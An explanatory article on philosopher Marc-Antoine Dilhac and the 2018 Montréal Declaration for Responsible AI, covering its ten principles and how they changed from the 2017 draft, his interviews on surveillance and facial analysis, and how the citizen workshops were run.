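# Marc-Antoine Dilhac's Talks and Interviews on the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI

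## The Montréal Declaration and its ten principles

The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence is a set of ten ethical principles for people and organisations that build, use or regulate AI. The Université de Montréal and the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's public research funder, published it on 4 December 2018 after a year of consultation with citizens, experts and industry. Each principle begins with one general sentence, followed by four to ten numbered clauses that explain it. There are 62 clauses in all. The declaration came with eight policy recommendations, according to the university's press release that day, *Developing AI in a responsible way* (2018). One calls for a policy on auditing and certifying AI systems.

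Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who initiated the Declaration in 2017 and chaired its scientific committee, worked on democratic theory before he turned to AI. He has a doctorate in political philosophy from Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne, teaches at the Université de Montréal, and in 2014 published a book on whether toleration is a risk for democracy. CIFAR's profile *Marc-Antoine Dilhac* lists public reason, secularism and reasonable accommodation among his subjects, which all concern how people with different convictions can share institutions. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, gave him a chair in 2019. That year he also founded Algora Lab, a university laboratory that works on deliberation about AI ethics, which he directs. He is also an associate academic member of Mila, Québec's AI research institute, according to Mila's *Marc-Antoine Dilhac*.

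### Dates and authors

The organisers first presented a draft of the declaration to the public at the close of the Forum on the Socially Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, held at Montréal's Palais des congrès on 2 and 3 November 2017. About 400 people from AI research, universities and government attended, as Travers reported in *Montreal Forum Tackles Ethics in AI* (2017). The draft listed seven values, each with a one-sentence principle. During 2018 the organisers consulted the public on it through library discussions, workshops, expert round tables and an online questionnaire. They released interim results on 14 June and the final text in December.

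*Démarche et méthodologie* (Dilhac and Abrassart, 2018), the first part of the Declaration's full report, explains that the preliminary version was meant only to start a discussion. The drafters therefore kept it thin, writing principles that almost anyone could accept and leaving the public to interpret and complete them.

Nine people wrote that first draft. Besides Dilhac, they included Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher who then directed Mila; Joëlle Pineau, a McGill University computer scientist who also ran Facebook's AI laboratory in Montréal; and Peter Railton, a moral philosopher at the University of Michigan. By December 2018 the committee had grown to eighteen, according to the credits in Université de Montréal's *La Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (2018). The new members included Sébastien Gambs, who works on privacy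 in large data sets, and Jocelyn Maclure, a philosopher who chaired Québec's commission on ethics in science and technology. Christophe Abrassart, a professor of design, shared the scientific direction with Dilhac and led the citizen deliberation, according to Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*. Dilhac led the committee, but the text is the group's work, and the credits don't list who wrote each clause.

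Dilhac and Abrassart acknowledge an earlier list, the 23 Asilomar principles of 2017, which came out of a three-day conference and which more than 1,200 researchers signed. They also share a worry that a European Commission advisory group voiced in March 2018, that uncoordinated lists of principles would invite "ethics shopping", with companies moving doubtful work to wherever standards are lowest. Adding another list does not address that problem by itself, and they justify theirs by the scale of the public consultation.

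### Values and principles

Dilhac and Abrassart use "value" to mean a good, such as well-being or autonomy, and "principle" to mean the rule that says how to treat that good. The principle for well-being is that we must increase the well-being of sentient beings, and the principle for autonomy is that we must respect the autonomy of moral beings.

If the only aim were to increase overall autonomy, deceiving one patient could be right whenever it left ten others freer, but a duty to respect autonomy would forbid it. The Declaration's final text includes both ideas, since its autonomy principle calls for respecting people's autonomy and increasing their control over their lives.

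Dilhac and Abrassart place all this within public ethics, meaning ethical reflection on collective choices that people must justify to others with different values. Their example is a doctor who wonders whether to tell a patient a depressing truth. As a question of public ethics, this concerns what anyone may expect from a person in the role of doctor and has little to do with that doctor's private morality. A society can settle it in a professional code or a law.

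### The ten principles

The official English text of Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists ten principles in this order: well-being, respect for autonomy, protection of privacy and intimacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, diversity inclusion, prudence, responsibility and sustainable development.

The well-being principle covers all sentient beings, including animals. An AI system may cause ill-being only where this allows a greater well-being that people could not attain otherwise. Under the autonomy principle, public institutions must not use AI to promote or discredit a particular conception of the good life, which applies a familiar demand of political liberalism to software. The privacy principle forbids making access to a digital service conditional on users giving up control or ownership of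 their personal data, a requirement that much of the advertising-funded internet would not meet. Under the solidarity principle, AI should not replace people in duties that require a quality human relationship, though it may make such relationships easier.

The equity principle requires industrial AI to be compatible with acceptable working conditions at every step, from mining through data processing to recycling. The diversity inclusion principle has a clause against locking people into a profile built from their past data, especially in education, justice and business. The sustainable development principle requires operators of data centres and other equipment to aim for the greatest energy efficiency and to limit greenhouse gas emissions over the whole life cycle. The committee knew that more efficient equipment can lead people to consume more in total, and its French glossary has an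 entry on this rebound effect.

The **democratic participation** principle has the most clauses (ten) and the most technical ones. If a system's decisions affect a person's life, quality of life or reputation, its creators must be able to understand the system, and its decisions should always be justifiable in language that users and affected people understand. The justification has to give the most important factors behind the decision, in the form we would expect from a human making the same decision. For example, a bank that refuses a mortgage on a system's advice would have to give the applicant the main reasons in ordinary words, much as a loan officer would.

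How demanding the intelligibility requirement is depends on the definitions. In the French glossary, a system is intelligible when a person with the necessary knowledge can understand its mathematical model and the processes that determine it. Nearly every neural network passes on a loose reading, because its builders know its architecture and how they trained it, but a great many would fail if the definition required knowing why the network arrived at one output and not another. The justification clause is harder to satisfy on a technicality, since knowing a model's mathematics is not the same as having a reason to give an applicant. But it is worded more weakly, because decisions *should* be justifiable, whereas creators *must* find the system intelligible.

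Other clauses under this heading deal with access. Relevant authorities and stakeholders must always be able to inspect the code of algorithms, including private ones. The code of decision-making algorithms that public authorities use must be open to everyone, unless misuse would carry a high risk of serious danger. AI research should remain open and accessible to all.

The principle of **prudence** limits that last clause. The committee asks for mechanisms to deal with dual use, where the same research can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Developers must test a system for reliability, security and integrity before they market it, whether or not they charge for it, and must open those tests to public authorities. If misuse of a system is highly probable and would endanger public health or safety, the committee considers it "prudent to restrict open access and public dissemination"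 of its algorithm.

The Declaration's limit on publishing dangerous algorithms is narrow. It applies only when the harm is both grave and probable, so it would not cover a system that gave someone a small chance of causing an enormous disaster. A more precautionary rule would let the size of the harm make up for its low likelihood. The Declaration also calls restriction only "prudent", whereas it says developers must test systems before they go on the market. The limit applies only to the public, and the authorities keep their right to inspect the code.

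**Responsibility**, the ninth principle, sets out which decisions must stay with a human. Its strictest clause says that human beings must always make the decision to kill and cannot transfer responsibility for it to a machine. For other decisions that affect someone's life, quality of life or reputation, the English and French texts differ. The English says a human being *must* take the final decision "where time and circumstance permit". The Université de Montréal's French text has no such exception, but it uses the weaker verb *devrait*, "should". For example, a self-driving car that has to brake within a fraction of a second could fall under the English exception, whereas under the French text its developers would be departing from a recommendation. The outcome may be the same, but the English gives more explicit support to a signatory who wants to automate urgent medical triage.

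Two further clauses cover responsibility for harm. Under the first, only humans can bear responsibility for decisions that stem from an AI system's recommendations. Under the second, it is not reasonable to blame the people who developed or used a system for damage it causes if it was reliable and used as intended. The French glossary defines reliability as a probability of success anywhere between 51% and 100%. Taken literally, the second clause would therefore excuse the makers of a system that fails almost half the time. The committee surely did not intend this, and the testing requirement under the prudence principle suggests a stricter standard, but nothing in the responsibility principle itself requires greater reliability.

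Dilhac and Abrassart describe a case in which Melody, a medical chatbot, gives a wrong diagnosis and a patient who follows its advice becomes gravely ill. They ask whether the blame lies with the algorithm, the developer, the company that profits or the body that certified the product. The Declaration rules out blaming the algorithm. If Melody was reliable and the patient used it normally, the Declaration also rules out blaming the developer and the user, which leaves nobody at fault for the harm. A compensation fund or a no-fault liability rule could cover such cases, but no clause in the Declaration provides for either.

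### From seven values to ten

The seven values of November 2017 were well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. The committee turned these into ten principles by splitting one, dissolving another and adding three.

Participants in the citizen workshops raised two kinds of concern about justice, and the interim report, Université de Montréal's *Bilan des délibérations citoyennes de la Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable* (2018), proposed splitting it into two principles: diversity, to prevent discrimination by finding mechanisms free of bias, and equity, to spread the benefits of AI and reduce inequality. The final text keeps both names, but the clause against discrimination, which covers biased algorithms, now comes first under equity. Diversity inclusion deals mostly with other matters, such as the standardisation of opinions, the make-up of AI research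 teams and monopolies.

In 2017, knowledge had its own principle, which was that AI should promote critical thinking and protect people from propaganda and manipulation. That heading is gone, but both parts remain as clauses under autonomy, one on digital literacy and critical thinking and the other against developing AI to spread lies and propaganda. The move makes sense if one thinks of knowledge as something people need to run their own lives.

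The additions were prudence, sustainable development and solidarity. The interim report had already proposed the first two, in response to concerns about trust and natural resources. It had also suggested a principle of transparency, which the final report renames explicability or justifiability. This did not become a separate principle, but its content was included under democratic participation, in the clauses on intelligible and justifiable decisions. Solidarity is harder to trace because the interim summary does not propose it. But under well-being, the summary records a wish to keep good human relationships between professionals and the people they serve, which is close to what several solidarity clauses protect.

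Some values kept their names but changed their meaning between the preliminary version of 2017 and the final one. Under the preliminary democracy principle, AI was to promote informed participation and debate. In the final version, citizens debate, scrutinise and control AI itself. Responsibility in 2017 was a duty on developers to work against the risks of their innovations. That duty now falls under prudence, and responsibility means that humans must not hand their decisions over to AI. The preliminary autonomy principle also called for responsible control of the autonomy of computer systems, but the final one concerns only human autonomy. The closest remaining provision is a clause under democratic participation requiring that people be able to verify at all times that systems do what they were programmed for.

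Dilhac and Abrassart write that the choice of this arrangement rests on the expectations people expressed and on a concern for coverage, balance and coherence. They add that the Declaration is not a plain transcript of what participants said. The committee interpreted their contributions, for example when it moved the clause on discrimination.

### Why the principles have no order

The committee numbered the principles but refused to rank them. The tenth counts as much as the first, though a reader may give one more weight than another in particular circumstances. Readers must also interpret the principles coherently, so that no conflict stops them from being applied. In general, one principle's field of application sets the limit of another's.

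In the report, Dilhac and Abrassart argue that developing AI brings fundamental values into conflict, and that a fixed order would sacrifice the same value every time, such as liberty to security or autonomy to well-being. Members of a democratic society legitimately hold all of these values but disagree about which matters most in a given case. Dilhac and Abrassart think the choice belongs to citizens and not to a minority, "fût-elle experte" (even an expert one), and a ranking in the text would have made it in advance. Dilhac (2019) used the label "une éthique pluraliste" (a pluralist ethics) in slides for a talk on research ethics, and gave the 1964 Helsinki declaration on medical research as one precedent.

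A good test is one of the dilemmas they list, whether to favour public safety through intelligent surveillance, including facial recognition, at the expense of individual liberties. For example, a city's police might want to scan faces in a public square to find wanted suspects.

The Declaration addresses safety, though none of its principles is named for security. The preamble lists better public safety among the benefits of AI, and under the solidarity principle, AI should help improve risk management. However, the privacy principle protects "personal spaces" from surveillance and gives people extensive control over the collection of their data. The protection of personal spaces may not extend to a public square, but the control over data does apply there, since people crossing the square have not agreed to the collection. The autonomy principle rules out oppressive surveillance that imposes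 a way of life, and the equity principle rules out a system that misidentifies one ethnic group more often than another.

Together, the clauses would stop the police from running the system in secret, because citizens should be able to deliberate on its objectives and limits, and its code must be public unless misuse would be seriously dangerous. The police also could not let it order an arrest without a human decision, except perhaps in an emergency under the English wording, or use it to pass judgement on how people live. The text does not settle whether the city may have a disclosed, tested and supervised system that looks for a short list of suspects. Under the Declaration one principle limits another, but the text does not define where that limit falls, so a police chief and a civil liberties lawyer could both sign it and still disagree.

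The Declaration's refusal to rank its principles is a defect for anyone who wants a verdict. A strict ranking would produce one, but often a bad one. If privacy always came first, the police could not scan a station for an abducted child, and if safety always came first, they could do almost anything. The refusal to rank is defensible as long as some public body actually holds the deliberation that the principles call for, because otherwise whoever runs the system will decide how to weigh them.

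The committee refused to decide in advance how to weigh the principles against each other, but some individual clauses allow no exceptions. Humans must *always* make the decision to kill, even if an automated weapon might add to public safety, and the authorities must *always* have access to code, even if a company would prefer to keep it secret.

### Voluntary, and so far unrevised

The Declaration often uses the word "must", but it is not binding. It is addressed to politicians and to people, organisations and companies that wish to take part in responsible AI development. Anyone may sign it, and no clause provides for inspection or penalties. The committee expected binding force to come from elsewhere. Its reading notes allow the principles to be translated into political language and interpreted in legal terms, and The Conversation's *The Montreal Declaration* describes them as a basis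 for new rules and laws.

The Université de Montréal presents the Declaration as an "open guidance document", to be adapted as knowledge, techniques and experience with AI change. Dilhac and Abrassart write that it would be unreasonable to call the Declaration final when major innovations arrive every two to five years. They wanted a permanent institution to continue the cycle of deliberation and recommendations.

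No revised version has appeared. In mid-2026 the official page, Université de Montréal's *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the same ten principles, with small differences in wording from the 2018 document, and offered the Declaration in ten languages. In December 2022, the university posted a notice about its report on the Declaration's first four years. The notice mentions outreach, implementation and priorities for increasing the Declaration's influence, but no change to the principles (Université de Montréal, 2022).

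Some clauses are still relevant, such as the one saying that users should easily be able to tell whether they are dealing with an AI system or a person. In 2018, Dilhac and Abrassart wrote that people usually spot a chatbot within a few minutes, often less. Chatbots have since become far more fluent, so the clause matters more now than when the committee wrote it. Other parts are based on an outdated view of AI. Dilhac and Abrassart describe intelligent machines as tools for well-defined tasks, and the French glossary calls a system reliable when it performs the task its makers designed it for. General-purpose models have no single such task, so it is unclear what their developers would have to show to meet the reliability test or to benefit from the clause that spares them blame.

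## What Dilhac says in interviews and talks

A committee wrote the Declaration, so its text does not show which ideas are Dilhac's own. His interviews and talks are a better guide. In the summer of 2018, during the public consultation, he answered three questions from Régis Meyran in the July–September issue of The UNESCO Courier, *Artificial Intelligence*.

### Surveillance in the Paris metro

Meyran first asked what issues arise from software that analyses people's behaviour on film. Dilhac gave the example of a trial in the corridors of Châtelet, a Paris metro station, where software continuously analysed camera images to detect acts of aggression and raise the alarm. He thought AI made video surveillance better at prevention. He said that for anyone who already accepts video surveillance, the only problem with using AI is the risk of error, which he called "not very high" because humans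 must make the final decision on whether to intervene.

Facial recognition errors are very common, Dilhac said, and a small glitch in an image can be enough for the software to mistake a face for a toaster. Although he had just called error the only problem, he also worried about a feeling of excessive surveillance, and about abuses if such systems used racial or social profiling. Perhaps he meant that error was the only problem for a system that just detects fights.

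For that kind of system, his argument about the final decision is partly right. If the software flags two teenagers who are play-fighting, the operator can look at the screen, see that nothing is wrong and leave them alone. Dealing with the false alarm takes a few seconds. The check works because the operator sees the same images as the software and is good at judging them.

The operator's check doesn't help when the software misses an assault, because no alarm goes off and the operator has nothing to decide. Staff may not see the assault themselves, since the main reason to install such software is that they can't watch every screen. False alarms also weaken the check. Assaults are rare compared with the number of people who walk through a large station, so most alarms would be false even if the software were fairly accurate, and an operator who has dismissed two hundred false alarms may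 dismiss a real one too. Other operators may send guards whenever an alarm goes off, a habit that psychologists call automation bias.

One of Dilhac's examples from later that year counts against him here. Melody, the medical chatbot in his report with Abrassart, only gives advice, and the patient makes the final decision about whether to follow it. The patient still becomes gravely ill, because most patients cannot check a diagnosis. Dilhac and Abrassart point out that Melody can't make sure that the user understands the diagnosis or knows how urgent the treatment is. A human decision protects people from a machine's mistakes only if that human has the time and evidence to disagree with the machine. The Declaration comes closer to this condition than the interview does, since it states that the final decision should be free and informed.

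Dilhac and Abrassart trace the question to the 1950s, when hospitals began to use algorithms to sort emergency patients and predict heart attacks. They cite Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. This is a problem for anyone who relies on human judgement to catch errors, because a person who overrules a machine can make the result worse. The better reason for keeping a human in charge may be that somebody then has to answer for the decision, and this reason holds even when the machine is more accurate.

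### A program that guesses sexual orientation

Meyran then asked which abuses Dilhac had in mind. Dilhac mentioned programs, already used in several countries, that are supposed to identify "terrorist behaviour" or "criminal character" from people's faces. He saw them as a return of physiognomy, the discredited theory that facial features reveal a person's character.

Dilhac's main example was the "AI gaydar", a program that Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang of Stanford University built in 2017 to guess from a photograph whether someone is homosexual. According to Dilhac, they meant it as a warning about the dangers of such techniques. He put its margin of error at only 20%, and objected that any real use of the program would stigmatise people and violate everyone's right not to disclose their sexual orientation.

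The 20% error rate is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 1,000 are gay, and that the program is wrong about 20% of the gay people and 20% of the others. It would correctly label 40 of the 50 as gay, but it would also mislabel 190 of the other 950. More than four in five of the 230 people it labeled gay would not be, so a police force that relied on it would be wrong about most of the people it accused.

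The objection about disclosure doesn't depend on error, because a perfect program would violate that right more thoroughly than a bad one. This is hard to reconcile with the remark that error is the only problem AI adds to surveillance. The two cases differ in what the software looks for. An assault in a station corridor is a public act that other passengers want someone to stop, whereas a person's sexual orientation is nobody else's business. Having a human make the final decision wouldn't be a safeguard here either, since an official looking at the same photograph can't tell whether the label is right.

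Calling physiognomy pseudo-science is also somewhat at odds with accepting that the program was right most of the time. Both can be true if the program picked up on hairstyles, glasses or how people pose for photographs, none of which is evidence of inborn character.

Dilhac concluded that scientific research without philosophical, sociological or legal guidance is likely to raise ethical problems, and that AI research urgently needed an ethical framework. The magazine calls for legislation in its introduction to the interview, but Dilhac does not in his printed answers. He also doesn't say there how the framework should have applied to Kosinski and Wang's work. If they meant to warn the public, they did so by building the thing they were warning about, and a useful framework would have to specify whether that is acceptable.

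### Enhanced humans

The last question was about eugenics. Dilhac replied that AI does not in itself lead to it. He accepted that intelligent robotics might help people with some disabilities, for example through sophisticated prostheses. Transhumanism is a movement to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. Dilhac said its "augmented man", with chips that expand memory or improve a person's ability to recognise faces, was still science fiction.

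The same issue of The UNESCO Courier has an article on the kind of prosthesis he meant. Engineers at Newcastle University had fitted a bionic hand with a camera that costs less than $1.50. The camera photographs an object, and software works out the object's shape and size and picks one of four grips. The wearer only has to glance in the right direction.

His answer is about what was technically possible in 2018, and he did not say whether enhancement would be wrong if it became possible. Surgeons have since put brain implants into paralysed patients to let them control a computer, which is still a medical use. His distinction between medical use and enhancement may be hard to maintain, because an implant that restored a patient's memory might also improve a healthy person's. He also didn't discuss using AI to choose embryos by their genes, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of eugenics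 than a memory chip.

### Everyday tools and menacing machines

In the 2018 report, Dilhac and Abrassart write that AI ethics differs from the ethics of nuclear power or genomics because it concerns everyday technologies. Their examples are search engines, spellcheckers, music recommendations, driverless metro trains and the algorithms banks use to manage investments. They say most people still associate AI with menacing, conscious machines that plan to get rid of human beings, an image they attribute partly to Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

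Dilhac made a similar argument when he presented the Declaration to the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons. According to openparliament.ca, he told its members that AI was changing the structure of society by automating administrative decisions that affect citizens' lives. He added that it changes the "architecture of choice" by setting people's default options. For example, if a phone shares its owner's location by default, most owners will probably share it without choosing to. He also said that personalised recommendations transform lifestyles and mentalities.

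The report's example of everyday AI is Inès, a chatbot that helps customers of an online shop. A customer may briefly think Inès is a person, but then its answers start to seem mechanical, and it misses jokes and odd questions. Dilhac and Abrassart use Inès to illustrate their claim that people soon spot a chatbot. They add that a chatbot that escaped detection for a reasonable time would pass the test the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 and, by that test, count as a machine that thinks.

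The claim about spotting chatbots is out of date. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego had judges chat by text for five minutes with a person and a chatbot at the same time, then say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

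Dilhac and Abrassart had not relied much on Turing's test. They presented it alongside the philosopher John Searle's story of a man in a closed room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a very complete instruction manual. The people outside think he understands them, but Searle argues that he doesn't, and that a computer wouldn't either. Dilhac and Abrassart find the debate fascinating but think nobody needs to settle it before asking which uses of AI are compatible with democratic values. A hospital that wants to use a chatbot has to decide what the chatbot may tell patients, whether or not it understands them.

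The emphasis on everyday tools accurately described how most people encountered AI in 2018. It is less convincing as a reason to set dangerous machines aside, because we can learn little from a technology's ordinary uses about the worst it could do. Dilhac and Abrassart do not say that such machines are impossible. The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia wrote in the same issue of The UNESCO Courier that machines pose no existential threat to humanity, but Meyran did not ask Dilhac whether they do.

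The report does discuss large-scale harm. Dilhac and Abrassart write that AI in the wrong hands could become a weapon of "domination massive" (mass domination) through control of private life, concentration of capital and new forms of discrimination. They also compare AI with nuclear research, which did not begin as an attempt to build bombs, though several programmes later had that aim. They therefore want people to watch where AI research is heading in universities, companies and government bodies. In both cases the danger is that people misuse the technology. Neither covers a system that its own developers can no longer control, which is what most worries many of those who now warn of catastrophic risk.

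### Who sets the ends

Dilhac and Abrassart argue that humans must together choose the ends that AI serves. They start from the idea that an intelligent being simplifies the world to control its surroundings better, much as an equation in mechanics describes a movement by leaving out most of its detail. This is largely a matter of rules and calculation, so people have been able to build machines that do some of it, from the abacus to the electronic calculator. They therefore see nothing wrong with the term "artificial intelligence", just as we call a mechanical arm an arm even though it has pulleys and cables instead of muscles and tendons.

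Dilhac and Abrassart argue, however, that intelligence is only one part of thought and that choosing what to aim for is not a calculation. They give the example of a country deciding whether to use nuclear weapons to kill as many people as possible and weaken an enemy. Its government can calculate the consequences, but the result has no moral meaning until someone has decided which goods count. They write that AI is not yet capable of this kind of reflection and will not be in the short or medium term. They say the Declaration rests on the postulate that collective human intelligence must define the ends of social life and, in light of them, the direction of AI development.

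The claim about what AI cannot do is the weak step in the argument. A current language model can set out several moral views of the nuclear example and defend one of them. Some people would call this reflection and others would call it imitation, which is the same dispute Searle raised. If the conclusion depended on who is right, each new model would make it less secure.

But Dilhac and Abrassart give a better reason when they explain why they consulted the public. AI affects everyone's life, so everyone should have a say in how it develops. This reason holds however capable the machines are. Dilhac and Abrassart already refuse to let a minority of human experts decide for everyone else how much privacy to give up for safety, and a machine that reasoned better than those experts would have no more right to decide.

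### Public ethics and the law

Dilhac and Abrassart use "ethics" to mean reflection on the values and principles behind our decisions when those decisions affect other people's legitimate interests. Public ethics also limits which arguments count, since people with different values have to be able to accept them. In the debate about whether doctors may lie to patients, someone could appeal to health, dignity or autonomy, but an appeal to one church's teaching would not be enough, because many people bound by the rule don't belong to that church.

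Shared values can still conflict. Dilhac and Abrassart imagine a medical application that uses personal data without consent to cure serious illnesses more effectively. People who value both well-being and consent may disagree about whether to accept it, depending on which they put first.

Besides blame, the report discusses how Melody should inform its users. Part of the answer is widely accepted in medical ethics, where doctors must let patients make a free and informed decision. But it is not obvious how a chatbot should do this. Melody could list every possible diagnosis, including ones the user cannot understand, or it could leave some out and decide for the user what matters.

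Dilhac and Abrassart also ask whether Melody should exist. Even if it diagnosed illnesses more accurately than doctors, patients might lose something essential in their relationship with a doctor, and a society could choose to spend the money on training more doctors. This is the strongest part of their account of public ethics, because it allows the answer that nobody should build the product. It also gives them a reply to people who think that AI ethics merely makes the industry look legitimate.

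The report is more definite about legislation than the interview. Dilhac and Abrassart write that public ethics can lead to new legislation, and that it stands neither beside the law nor above it. They say the law has to change in some areas, though not every recommendation requires this. They also complain that people too often forget such reports as soon as they come out, and they want the debate to continue where officials make political and legal decisions.

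In 2020, Dilhac ran an international deliberation for UNESCO about its recommendation on the ethics of AI, according to his speaker page for the DeepFest conference. In 2021, he supervised and analysed a European consultation for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that was preparing a legal instrument on AI. This work suggests that he sees a place for binding rules, though it does not show which rules he would choose.

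### The 2023 round table and the 2024 panel

On 1 February 2023, Algora Lab brought members of the Declaration's scientific committee together with three Mexican specialists who wanted to apply its principles in the state of Jalisco. Montreal Declaration Responsible AI's *An international roundtable on the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI* (2023) lists Dilhac, Bengio and Abrassart among the participants from Québec. Two of the Mexican specialists worked for fAIr LAC, one as its coordinator and the other as legal coordinator of its ethical risk committee. The group discussed the Declaration's aims, how to put its principles into practice, and how the document might change. Catherine Régis, another participant, was in charge of renewing the Declaration at the Université de Montréal, so the university was at least considering a revision.

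The playwright Dominique Leclerc filmed the discussion and interviewed some participants for a play about responsible AI. She had taken part in the 2018 consultation as a citizen. The play, a joint project of the university, the Duceppe theatre and her company, is meant to interest the public in how societies govern AI.

On 5 March 2024, Dilhac spoke at DeepFest, an AI conference in Riyadh, on a 40-minute panel called "Collaborative Futures: AI, Geopolitics, and Sustainable Development". The programme listed him as a member of the Canadian government's AI advisory council and co-chair of its working group on public awareness. Speaking in Saudi Arabia fits one of the 2018 report's aims, to open the discussion to citizens of less democratic societies, though a panel at a technology conference mostly reaches people from the industry.

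The published notices for the round table and the panel do not quote Dilhac, so they are not evidence of what he thinks about ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months before the round table, or about the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Bengio, his longtime collaborator, signed that letter and has since warned of catastrophic risks from AI, but this does not show that Dilhac agrees with him. Montreal Declaration Responsible AI's *Article de presse*, a list of press coverage posted in August 2023, includes a headline calling for democratic debate on the development of AI. The headline sounds very much like Dilhac, but the list does not name him as the article's author or interviewee.

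## How the citizen workshops worked and what they found

Dilhac and Abrassart wanted citizens to decide together what AI should be for, and the 2018 consultation was their attempt to organise this. It consisted mainly of workshops in Québec. They report that about fifteen workshops brought together more than 500 citizens, experts and representatives of interested organisations.

The dates are less clear. In one place they write that the workshops took three months, in another that they ran from February to October 2018, and in a third that the whole process lasted until November. Déclaration de Montréal's *La coconstruction de l'automne 2018* (2018) gives "31 April", which does not exist, as the end of the main activities. Most likely the Québec workshops took about three months from February, and the later dates include a workshop in Paris on 9 October. The figure of 500 was already in the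 June interim report, so it does not depend on the autumn events.

### From the draft to the proposals

Participants tested the seven values in the preliminary version. The organisers wanted to know where those values would be difficult to apply in practice and what Québec could do about it. Dilhac and Abrassart distinguish the workshops from an opinion poll, which might ask people whether they fear that AI will replace judges. They wanted participants to argue for their answers and turn them into recommendations.

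The citizen cafés were three-hour sessions in public libraries. After a half-hour introduction to AI and its ethical problems, participants split into three or four tables of six to ten people, each with a facilitator and a theme. They stayed at the same table throughout, instead of rotating as in an ordinary "world café", so that they could discuss the theme in more depth. Everyone received a booklet with the draft principles, a glossary and examples of the kinds of measures they might propose.

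The co-construction days ran from 8.30 am to 4.30 pm, at an arts centre in Montréal and a museum in Québec City. More experts and organisations took part, and participants worked on problems in the morning and recommendations in the afternoon.

Each table started from one of eighteen prospective scenarios written by the team, all set in Québec in 2025, on health, education, work, the smart city, and justice and policing. In one, 80-year-old Soline lives with a robot that sends her family predictions about her health, some of which she may not want to share. In another, a judge puts a woman on probation against the advice of an algorithm that gives her an 80% chance of reoffending. The algorithm doesn't account for a new rehabilitation programme because there is no past data on it.

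Participants first used sticky notes to list the ethical problems they saw, then discussed them and voted with coloured stickers for the two or three that mattered most. Next, they proposed measures that Québec could adopt between 2018 and 2020. Finally, they wrote the front page of an imaginary 2020 newspaper announcing one of their ideas, which made them think about who would run it and how long it would take to set up.

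Committees of researchers and professionals then analysed the proposals and developed them into recommendations, while the Declaration's scientific committee revised the principles.

### Why experts and citizens sat together

Dilhac and Abrassart expected two objections to consulting the public: that people know too little about the technology, and that demagogues can play on their prejudices. They reply that ordinary people can handle complex questions if the group is diverse, it has reliable information beforehand, the discussion is moderated, and the organisers repeat the exercise with many small groups.

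Moderation matters because discussion can push a group towards an extreme. A group that starts out wary of AI, for example, may well end up hostile to it. The team used facilitators and also wrote unexpected events into the scenarios to change the direction of discussions.

The experts were there to help citizens reason, for example by explaining how an algorithm learns to diagnose an illness. The ethicists were also meant to tell participants when an argument was mistaken or biased, and why. This gave them much influence, since people often disagree about which moral arguments are mistaken.

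Dilhac and Abrassart admit that experts have biases of their own. Experts can be too hopeful or too gloomy about a technology they know well, and they tend to be overconfident when they predict where their field is going. Dilhac and Abrassart thought that having experts take part as citizens would reduce these biases and make other participants less likely to defer to the experts. It may have reduced the biases, because an expert at a mixed table has to answer questions that colleagues would not ask. It is more doubtful that it reduced deference, because a professor seated next to a library user still has a professor's status. The published results count tables, so they cannot show whose ideas prevailed.

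Dilhac and Abrassart also borrow an argument from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If the members of a group judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and larger groups do better. If each of 45 people has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 91% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 9% of the time, so a larger group does better only when its members are competent.

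Dilhac and Abrassart concede that discussion breaks the condition of independence. They think a well-run discussion makes up for this by making people more competent, and that holding many separate discussions restores the advantage of numbers. Their argument is only partly convincing, because the tables all used the same booklet and many used the same scenario, so a mistake in the materials could have misled all of them.

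Condorcet's result also assumes that the question has a right answer. Whether hackers can take over a fleet of cars has one, but how much privacy to give up for a better diagnosis may not. For questions like the second, a better reason to consult the public is that AI affects everyone.

### Sharing the street with self-driving cars

Dilhac and Abrassart follow one table at a library workshop from start to finish. Its eight members were interested in new technology and often walked or cycled with their families.

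In their scenario, two Montréal boroughs have given priority to self-driving electric cars. The cars usually travel at 25 km/h, but at rush hour they may reach 50 on a few main roads, where the city has put up barriers to keep pedestrians out. They run in "altruistic" mode, which protects the greatest number of people even at the passenger's expense. Cyclists who resent the barriers protest by throwing themselves in front of the cars, knowing the cars will avoid hitting them.

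Robin secretly switches his partner Samia's car to "selfish" mode because he loves her and wants her to be safe. When a protester called Laurène jumps the barrier, the car prioritises Samia's safety and badly injures Laurène. The technicians at the traffic centre had also failed to slow the car.

The participants asked on their sticky notes who was responsible for the accident, whether anyone could trace people's journeys, and whether rich districts would get better roads than poor ones. After about 45 minutes of discussion they voted for three problems:

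- **Security.** Hackers could easily break into a centralised traffic system. The more smoothly such a system coordinates the cars, the more damage an attack could do.
- **Justice.** The system could exclude people by social class, for example by giving some passengers VIP settings and slower trips to those from poor districts.
- **Well-being and autonomy.** People could lose spontaneity and freedom of movement, and the system would know where they were.

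Security was not one of the seven values in the draft, so the participants added it themselves.

In the second round they made six proposals, of which Dilhac and Abrassart describe three. The first was training in "collective vigilance", something like a driving licence for living alongside these cars. The second was a committee of interested parties to deal with incidents and injustices, with the power to make decisions and not just give advice. The third was that the city evaluate its urban plan during the transition.

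Their front page, dated 13 March 2020, announced the first workshop in "autonomous mobility literacy". Québec's public libraries would teach people how to share the street with autonomous cars, what the rules were, how the algorithms were set and how to join the city's decision-making committee. The workshop would also include test rides.

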